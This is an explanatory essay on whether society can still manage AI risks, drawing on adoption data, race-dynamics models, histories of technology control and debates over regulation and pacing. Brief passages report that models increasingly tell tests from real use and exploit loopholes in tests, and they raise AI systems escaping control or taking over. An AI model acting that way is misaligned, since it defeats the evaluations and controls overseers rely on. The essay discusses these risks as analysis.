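# Can the Risks of AI to Society Still Be Managed, and Which Interventions Remain?

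## What does it mean to manage AI risks once the transition is under way?

Managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means making harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. Governments try to do this with laws and treaties, AI companies with testing and safeguards, and hospitals, banks and schools by preparing for what the systems can do. Most of the concern is about general-purpose systems, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, program a computer or carry out a long task with little supervision. The most capable of these systems at a given time are called frontier models.

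The AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over a large share of the work people now do and the decisions they now make. It has already begun, and some observers conclude that it is therefore too late to manage its risks. This claim could mean several things, some much more plausible than others, and whether it is true depends partly on how far the transition has progressed.

### How far the transition has gone

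OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. CTV News reported that the company had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, and seven months later OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion. AI use is uneven across the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

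*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs estimates that companies' capital spending on AI will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. US investment in AI hardware alone is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of the country's economic output.

There is no single figure for how many businesses use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the main measures and attributes their differences to whom each one covers and what it counts as use. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) breaks down the official US survey by firm size, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

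| Whom the measure covers | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, representative Census Bureau survey, latest reading | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| US firms with 250 or more employees, same survey, October 2026 | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% | Willison |
| US customers of the payments company Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Benaich |
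| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, paper of February 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Respondents in 97 countries, McKinsey survey, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

The Census figure is the best guide to American business as a whole, and it is rising quickly, from 19.8% in early May to 25.0% in the reading Goldman published at the start of December. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but this claim is too strong because the data cover a payments company's customers, not all businesses.

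But AI use can be very shallow. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Investment is therefore far ahead of the change in how most firms work, and this affects what people can still alter.

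### Four kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI, and cyberattacks are the clearest case. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminals and groups with links to states already use such tools. Defenders can use the same skill to repair the software first, and it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

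Accidents and loss of control are harms that nobody intended. They range from a model inventing a fact or writing faulty code to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. A worrying development between these extremes is that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control. That judgement needs redoing for newer models, because their evidence stops before December 2025 and their list of leading models includes GPT-5, while OpenAI was presenting GPT-6 Astra by September 2026.

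Economic disruption is harm to people's livelihoods from the spread of AI, even where every system works as its makers intended. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink because departing workers aren't replaced. The monthly numbers also vary widely. US employers attributed 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. The October figure offers little reassurance, because companies have tended to save their automation layoffs for recessions. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes this finding to the bank's economist Joseph Briggs.

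Concentration of power is the risk that a few companies, governments or people gain control over things everyone else depends on. Few organizations can build a leading AI system from scratch, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When one of them changes how its model answers questions about an election, the change can reach over a billion people who had no say in it within a week.

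The international classification by Bengio and colleagues has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is what this sorting calls misuse, and malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Autonomy is closest to concentration of power, since both concern who makes decisions. Concentration of power has no chapter in their report and appears only in a foreword by an Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. This is probably because the report's scope was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it is no reason to think the risk is small.

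### The dilemma of control

The worry that society will act too late to control a technology is much older than ChatGPT. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society could easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. The design is still changing, and most effects appear only once many people use it. By the time the harms are clear, firms, workers and customers have adapted to the technology and resist changes to it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

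Policymakers now face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects emerges slowly, so acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm.

Controlling a technology late is costly and slow, but the historical record shows that it is possible. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but that industrial democracies have often overcome it. For example, they reduced pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power looked harder to control because rare failures in complex systems defy advance calculation. But these industries had a limited number of facilities, competent operators, and several layers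 of protection to keep one fault from becoming a disaster, which made control easier.

The same article lists kinds of risk that societies have handled badly, including risks with newly identified causes, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". That last phrase fairly describes general-purpose AI, but training frontier models looks more like the nuclear case, with few sites and few operators. AI seems to belong partly in each group, so a rule that works on the handful of companies training frontier models may do nothing about the millions of people running smaller ones.

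Letting controls lag and then catch up, as in the car example, works only if the damage in the meantime is tolerable and reversible. The article raises this caveat about nature, which may collapse suddenly instead of degrading slowly. The same caveat applies at least as strongly to a loss of control over AI.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that the literature cites the problem far more than the remedies. The central remedy is corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover early and undo easily, and keeping alternatives available. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it the day someone finds a fault, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A tax office that keeps enough trained staff to work without its AI supplier has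 also made a corrigible decision, at some expense.

### Momentum without fate

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, used the term "technological momentum" to explain why technologies become harder to control as they grow. Society can do a lot to shape a technology while it is young. As a large system grows, it accumulates equipment, trained people, organisations and habits that suit its existing direction, which makes it harder to redirect. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of cars in America, where mass ownership led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport. After that, the dense cities that buses and trams had served well were no longer there to return to.

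Momentum differs from technological determinism, which *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. For a determinist, politics can only adjust to the changes technology causes. Momentum varies in degree and grows over time, and people create it through their choices.

Hughes's best evidence against determinism is London's electricity supply in the early twentieth century. Chicago had one consolidated system with a few large power stations, while Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. British engineers were no worse than American ones, but Parliament had passed a series of laws from 1882 that kept supply within the boundaries of local governments, some of them medieval in origin, because local authorities could not regulate a network that ran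 beyond their borders. These laws shaped the technology at a very basic level. They also made electricity in London expensive and kept usage low, which shows that a society can steer a technology and still get poor results. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a commentary on Hughes's history, likewise presents the course of these networks as a joint result of social pressures and technical possibilities.

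The adoption figures suggest that AI's momentum is building unevenly. Capital spending of a trillion dollars a year gives owners, lenders and builders strong reasons to keep going. But three quarters of US firms do not yet report using AI, and many of the rest could probably change suppliers or working methods without much difficulty. This will not last if adoption keeps climbing at its present rate, which is part of the reason to act early on how organisations use AI.

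Beliefs about momentum also matter. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that, whether or not technology drives history, there are real consequences when influential people believe it does. For example, a minister who is sure that nothing can change the course of AI will not fund inspectors, even if their work might have made a difference.

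### Three senses of "too late"

It is surely too late to prevent general-purpose AI as a whole, since more than a billion people use it and copies of open-weight models sit on computers all over the world. But there is still time to prevent particular dangerous capabilities or systems, except those that have already spread beyond control. Prevention here means stopping anyone from building or releasing them. One example is a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could give this kind of help.

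A second claim is that nobody can now influence the pace of AI or the form it takes. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without ending it, for example by requiring official approval before a company trains a larger model. Form includes who owns the systems, what they may do unsupervised, and how well they are aligned, meaning how reliably they pursue what their developers and users intend. London's electricity supply shows that law can change a technology's form well after it arrives. The main argument for the second claim is rivalry, since formal models of technology races suggest that competitors may cut back on safety to stay ahead.

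The most pessimistic claim is that nobody can now limit the harm. The matching response is adaptation, meaning changes in society that reduce the harm an AI capability does once it exists. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense in their framework for societal adaptation. Examples include backups that let a hospital keep working through a cyberattack and income support for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to fail some of the time, so they consider a society's resilience (its ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks) a necessary part of managing the risk.

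These responses affect one another. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into most hospital networks. Never releasing the model would be prevention. Delaying its release for six months while hospitals repair their software would be pacing, and the repairs would be adaptation. The delay would achieve little unless hospitals used it to make the repairs, which might otherwise come too late.

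Managing a risk means making it lower than it would otherwise have been, not eliminating it. Aviation risk is well managed, for example, but aircraft still crash. Partial measures can together reduce a risk substantially. In a hypothetical country that expects one serious AI-assisted attack on its hospitals every two years, at a cost of $1 billion each, the expected loss is $500 million a year. Safeguards that stop half the attacks reduce this to $250 million, and backups that cut the damage from the rest by 60% reduce it to $100 million. The two measures remove four fifths of the expected loss, even though neither is especially effective alone and some attacks still get through.

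This reasoning suits harms that recur and from which people recover, but it applies much less well to a permanent loss of control over AI. A society cannot average that loss over later years, and it may not be able to adapt afterward. Managing that risk therefore depends almost entirely on prevention and pacing, the two responses that the speed of the transition makes most difficult.

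## Do competition and rivalry make it too late?

Four arguments lead people to conclude that it is too late to control the risks of AI: competitors cannot risk slowing down, dangerous knowledge spreads too easily to contain, AI develops faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and investors have committed too much money to turn back. All four are partly true, but they apply to different responses. For example, the competition that keeps companies from delaying their next models may have no effect on whether a hospital keeps good backups.

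### Racing

The argument from racing assumes that whoever first builds a much more capable AI system gains a very large advantage. Precautions take time and money, so a careful competitor is more likely to lose. Because nobody can rely on rivals to be careful, every competitor cuts precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes this reasoning, likens it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks.

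In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

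Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values its own safe win at 1 and the other team's at 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5. The second team would therefore try to win, and the leader would have to lower its own safety in response. This stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. The second team could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5). It therefore gives up, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

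In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely when the race is close and the teams are hostile. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.2. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

What the teams know also matters. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for races with a maximum capability of 2, averaged over all the leads that could arise by chance.

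| Race | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger here because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. But this result depends on assuming that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets luck affect who wins. Openness then often made the race safer, because teams that discovered they were far apart competed less.

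*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

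A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Three evenly matched firms each value winning at 10 and a catastrophe at −100, and the winner's AGI has a 15% chance of causing one. Winning is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that withdraws still faces the catastrophe its rivals may cause. If withdrawing leaves the risk unchanged, it is worth −15. Staying in gives the firm a one-in-three chance of winning and is worth about −12. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita is dean, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

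In both models, crowded races are usually more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When capability matters far more to winning than skimping on safety, and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer. With a maximum capability of 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. Armstrong's teams each bring their own capability, but firms in the Chicago model share a fixed pool of resources, so each new entrant makes the race more dangerous by leaving the others with less to spend on safety.

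The models also differ in how they score disaster. Armstrong and colleagues score no outcome below zero, so a race can never have a negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow AGI to be worse than no AGI, which seems more realistic. Their policy conclusions are therefore less familiar. Merging firms can reduce the danger, and so can a cautious public project or a firm's credible commitment to go slower, which leads its rivals to slow down too. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work.

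### Why rivals might still slow down

In both of these models, competitors decide once and cannot react to each other, but real companies adjust their plans every few months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety improves at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk generally grows as the gap between capability and safety widens.

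If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, self-interest can lead them to pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety improves, without government involvement. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Pacing becomes stable once the effective disaster rate from racing reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and racing stops being stable above 1. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety improved at 90% of top speed, and profits responded to capability in the same way, these thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

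But Fudenberg and Koh attach two demanding conditions. First, firms must be able to see what their rivals are building, because a company with a hidden internal model can build a large lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues warned about such information because in a single contest, knowing that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut corners, but in a continuing contest it lets a firm hold back on condition that the rival does too. Second, safety must not have fallen too far behind, or the leader will race forever because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Of all the results in these models, this comes closest to a point of no return. Nobody knows how near it is, because the model's numbers are not estimates of the actual AI industry.

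Other models are more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing can be the only rational strategy even under existential risk. Everyone would suffer the catastrophe no matter who caused it, so fear of it gives no single competitor a reason to hold back. But the paper also finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment, because it imposes a cost on the developer responsible that its rivals do not bear. A model of competition between states by the research organisation RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. Whether states can escape this pressure through mutual restraint is a separate problem from whether companies can.

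The racing argument shows that restraint by one competitor alone is fragile, but not that joint restraint is impossible. Joint restraint depends largely on how dangerous the competitors themselves think the race is, because two firms that privately put the risk near zero will race regardless of the actual risk.

### Whether AI competition is a race

All the models in which racing prevails assume a large prize for coming first. The law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute this premise in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026). They argue that the space race had a finish line on the Moon, but military and commercial competition in AI has none. In their view, a state could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, and politicians who intend such a policy of war should defend it openly.

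Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's progress helps its followers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Followers can also train a model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies did this using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Customers switch easily between models, which weakens the commercial advantage of coming first. Arbel and Tokson also fear that belief in a race creates one, since each country sees the other's investment as a threat.

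The main exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A small lead could then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would last, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would limit growth. Their doubt is reasonable, but they cannot rule out a lasting lead. Another RAND report examines when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one, and warns against misjudging the situation in either direction. A government that sees even a modest chance of a permanent lead may decide to race.

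Their critique does weaken the claim that a country must abandon safety rules to survive. If a rival will match any advance within months, racing recklessly gives a country a lead of only those months. But the ease with which advances leak to rivals also makes AI harder to contain.

### The spread of knowledge and open-weight models

The argument from spread does not depend on a race. Researchers publish their methods, and several companies release open-weight models, which nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can remove. These models soon catch up with closed ones. Controls on the leading companies would therefore only delay everyone's access to the same dangerous capability.

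Open-weight models are only a short time behind closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both general and cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures hacking skills. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

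| What the estimate covers | Lag behind the closed frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Cyber ability, leading models up to June 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
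| Cyber ability, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. General scores can also overstate open models' abilities in the most dangerous skills. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights were released. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model never achieved full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. All these lags are also measured from public releases, and companies may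 have had equally capable models in private earlier.

The argument from spread is decisive for models that people have already downloaded, but much weaker for models that nobody has yet trained. Someone has to pay to train a leading model and then choose to release its weights, and few organisations are in a position to do so. A capability that exists only in one company's closed model can still stay there, at least until another developer reproduces it. Export controls on AI chips are one attempt to delay that.

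A few months' delay is also useful in itself. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But its estimate of the gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, has since narrowed. Repairs can also help attackers, so defenders gain little from an early warning if they take too long to install them. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

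### Koonin's case against controlling development

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US Under Secretary for Science, wrote *Regulating AI Development* (2026) for Stanford's Hoover Institution. He distinguishes regulating AI's uses from regulating its development. Governments can regulate how people within their borders use AI in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, and many already do. Development, meaning the research and large training runs that produce more capable models, happens in many countries at once, so no single government can decide which capabilities will exist. Koonin thinks calls to "regulate AI" confuse the two and make controlling development look more feasible than it is.

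One of the three structural constraints he identifies is verification. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He thinks AI is harder still to verify, because a data centre training a model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

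National self-interest is another obstacle to an international agreement on AI. Countries keep agreements while it is easy to do so and break them when they become burdensome, as many did with their climate commitments. The temptation to cheat is greater with AI because it brings military as well as economic power. A treaty could also restrain the wrong side, because open democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states could evade the rules in secret.

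The last constraint is that AI has valuable uses. Few countries lost much by giving up nuclear weapons, but a limit on AI could mean slower drug discovery and worse diagnoses. Doctors, farmers and software developers would have reasons to oppose it, and Koonin doubts that any government could keep it in place for long.

He therefore expects little from mandatory safety tests before release. He has more respect for supervision modelled on bank examination, but points out that banks depend on charters, deposit insurance and the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. His own agenda has six parts:

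- Governments should admit that no framework can stop everyone from developing capable AI.
- AI companies operating in the US should document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and give a government body confidential access.
- Public money should go into defences, such as stronger infrastructure, protection of model weights, and the ability to detect and counter hostile AI systems.
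- The US should treat its lead in AI as a policy goal in itself, because democratic societies can hold developers to account.
- Countries should seek narrow agreements against a few extreme uses of AI: weapons that kill without real human oversight, help with designing biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces.
- Governments should fund interpretability research, which tries to establish what a model has learned and how it will behave.

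Most of this agenda would be worth adopting even if Koonin is wrong about the limits of control. But the constraints he describes vary more between models than he suggests. He writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". That is plausible for a modest model but wrong for a frontier model, which only a few organisations can train, at a few sites. Verification is much more promising for the next very large training run than for copies of existing models, where it is close to hopeless.

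Self-interest also gives a developer a reason for caution if the developer would share in the disaster. A country that burns coal passes most of the damage on to others, but a country that loses control of an AI system may be the first one harmed. Pacing does not take away beneficial applications. A hospital can keep using its current diagnostic system while a company waits to train a larger model, although patients would wait longer for any improvement. Koonin also concedes that non-proliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, and slowing it was very valuable.

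Koonin's call for American leadership is also in tension with Arbel and Tokson's claim that a leader's advances soon reach its rivals. If they are right, the US would have to keep accelerating to stay ahead, and each acceleration would lead its rivals to speed up too. Koonin's proposal for supervision includes the power to require mitigations before a problem becomes a crisis, which is already a form of regulating development, at least within one country.

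### Development faster than institutions

AI may also advance faster than governments can oversee it, even without a leak or a foreign rival. Capabilities improve continuously, while lawmakers, courts and inspectors work slowly, so rules arrive after the systems they address have become obsolete. Epoch AI finds that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the frontier advances by about 8 points, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, roughly every seven months, and legislation easily takes longer than that.

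How far institutions fall behind AI depends on how fast each advances, and people can influence both. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, "safety" can include institutional preparedness. If preparedness improves at half the speed of AI, two years of unrestrained development leave it one year's worth of AI progress behind, and catching up takes a two-year pause. At a quarter of the speed, catching up takes six years. A small improvement in how quickly institutions learn therefore makes the later pause much shorter, while postponing action makes it longer and harder to accept.

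Institutions do not have to match AI's progress in every respect. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents within days and a rule that hospitals test their backups both remain useful when a new model appears. Rules tied to a particular model size or test score go out of date much faster. Many harms also occur when people use AI, and most US firms still don't report using it at all, so regulators of banks or schools have more time to act than the pace of model releases suggests. Regulators have much less time to address a danger that starts inside a developer's laboratory.

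### Money already committed

The last argument is that no country will accept limits on AI that threaten the wealth invested in it. Companies are spending a trillion dollars on AI in a single year, and their owners and lenders will lose heavily unless AI keeps improving and sales keep growing. These investors can fund lobbying, and governments that depend on the investment for economic growth will listen.

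However, money already spent is no reason in itself to spend more, and much of what it bought would keep its value under slower development, since data centres can earn revenue by running existing models. The investment is also riskier than the argument assumes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among investors that cheap open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin frontier companies' profit margins. If that happened, funding for the fastest development could shrink without any new law.

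The sum is also not large compared with what a catastrophe would cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years and some 340 million Americans, this comes to about $1.7 trillion a year, well above $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide. The comparison holds only if the risk is that high and the spending would remove it. It also leaves out the political difficulty that a few investors would bear the losses from slower development while everyone would benefit.

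Investors also have a reason to favour caution, though, since a disaster would destroy their assets too. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics suspect that established companies want the government to help keep out competitors. Another possible explanation comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which a firm supports industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The companies may have both motives, and voicing support is much easier than delaying a product.

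### What the arguments rule out

Only the spread of open-weight models makes prevention impossible, and only for capabilities that people can already download. Prevention is still possible for a capability that no one has built or that only a few closed models have, but it has to cover every developer who could reproduce and publish it. Because companies are racing, if one refuses to build a dangerous system, another will probably build it before long.

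Racing, slow institutions and money already committed all make it harder to pace AI development, but they don't rule it out. Pacing requires competitors who take the danger seriously, can observe one another's progress and have not let safety fall too far behind. Each year of unrestrained development makes that last condition harder to meet.

The AI race and the money already committed to it barely affect adaptation, since a bank can repair its software whatever AI companies do. The spread of open-weight models makes adaptation more urgent, and it often has to happen within months. Slow institutions are the greater obstacle, because public hospitals, schools and benefit offices are among those that have to adapt.

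## What supports the claim that the risks can still be reduced?

Most risks from AI vary in degree and recur every year, so acting late can still reduce them. A country that fails to protect its hospitals against AI-assisted attacks in 2026 faces the same danger in 2027. Protections it adds then come too late for the first year's attacks, but they will help for as long as the danger lasts.

The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that can happen only once, if the risk is spread over time. If, for illustration, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2% each year, the chance of one within 20 years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Measures that immediately halved the yearly risk would reduce this to 18%. If the same measures came five years late, the chance would be 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 22%. The delay adds four percentage points of risk, which is a lot when the stakes are this high,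 but late action still removes 11 of the 15 points that prompt action would have removed.

A weak measure taken now can reduce the risk as much as a stronger one taken later. Cutting the yearly risk by a quarter immediately leaves a 26% chance of catastrophe, the same as waiting ten years and then halving it. A government that can get half of what it wants today should usually accept it, unless doing so makes the other half harder to get.

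Nobody knows the real yearly risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting any number on it. Insurers can price car accidents because they have many past cases, and poker players can calculate odds because they know the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the 2% figure, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Halving any small, steady yearly risk removes about half of the 20-year total, and waiting five years to do so forfeits about a quarter of that benefit. The argument holds only if the risk is fairly steady and partial measures reduce it.

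### When late or partial measures stop working

The table shows how much depends on when the danger falls.

| How the risk is spread over 20 years | Chance of catastrophe with no measures | Yearly risk halved at once | Yearly risk halved after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 33% | 18% | 22% |
| 2% a year at first, doubling every five years | 80% | 54% | 56% |
| 18% a year for two years, then none | 33% | 17% | 33% |

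If the yearly risk grows over time, delaying measures by five years makes little difference because most of the danger still lies ahead. But halving that yearly risk only once would still leave a more than even chance of catastrophe, so the measures have to keep getting stronger. If the whole risk falls within the next two years, measures that take effect in five years are useless.

Some researchers fear something close to the last row. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes it as substantial evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field, is less than two years away without a slowdown. Jurkovic thinks that if the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe will often require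 a pause or very aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a similar warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Many others remain sceptical of such short timelines. Jurkovic still favours steps that could work within a year, such as persuading the companies to slow down without waiting for a government.

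Partial measures may also fail to reduce the risk at all. If the first superintelligent system would escape any control its makers know how to build, hospital backups and filters that block dangerous questions would not lower the chance of disaster. It would fall only if the makers did not build the system or learned how to control it first.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish risks that are uncertain because we lack information from risks that depend on events that haven't happened yet. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade depends on future events, so more observation won't resolve it. The yearly 2% in the example above is a risk of this second kind. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment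 is more like the asteroid, in that it may turn out to be no risk at all, and we could learn this through research. But we could also learn that the danger is close to certain. In that case partial measures may not reduce the damage proportionally, just as an asteroid pushed half as far as necessary would still hit.

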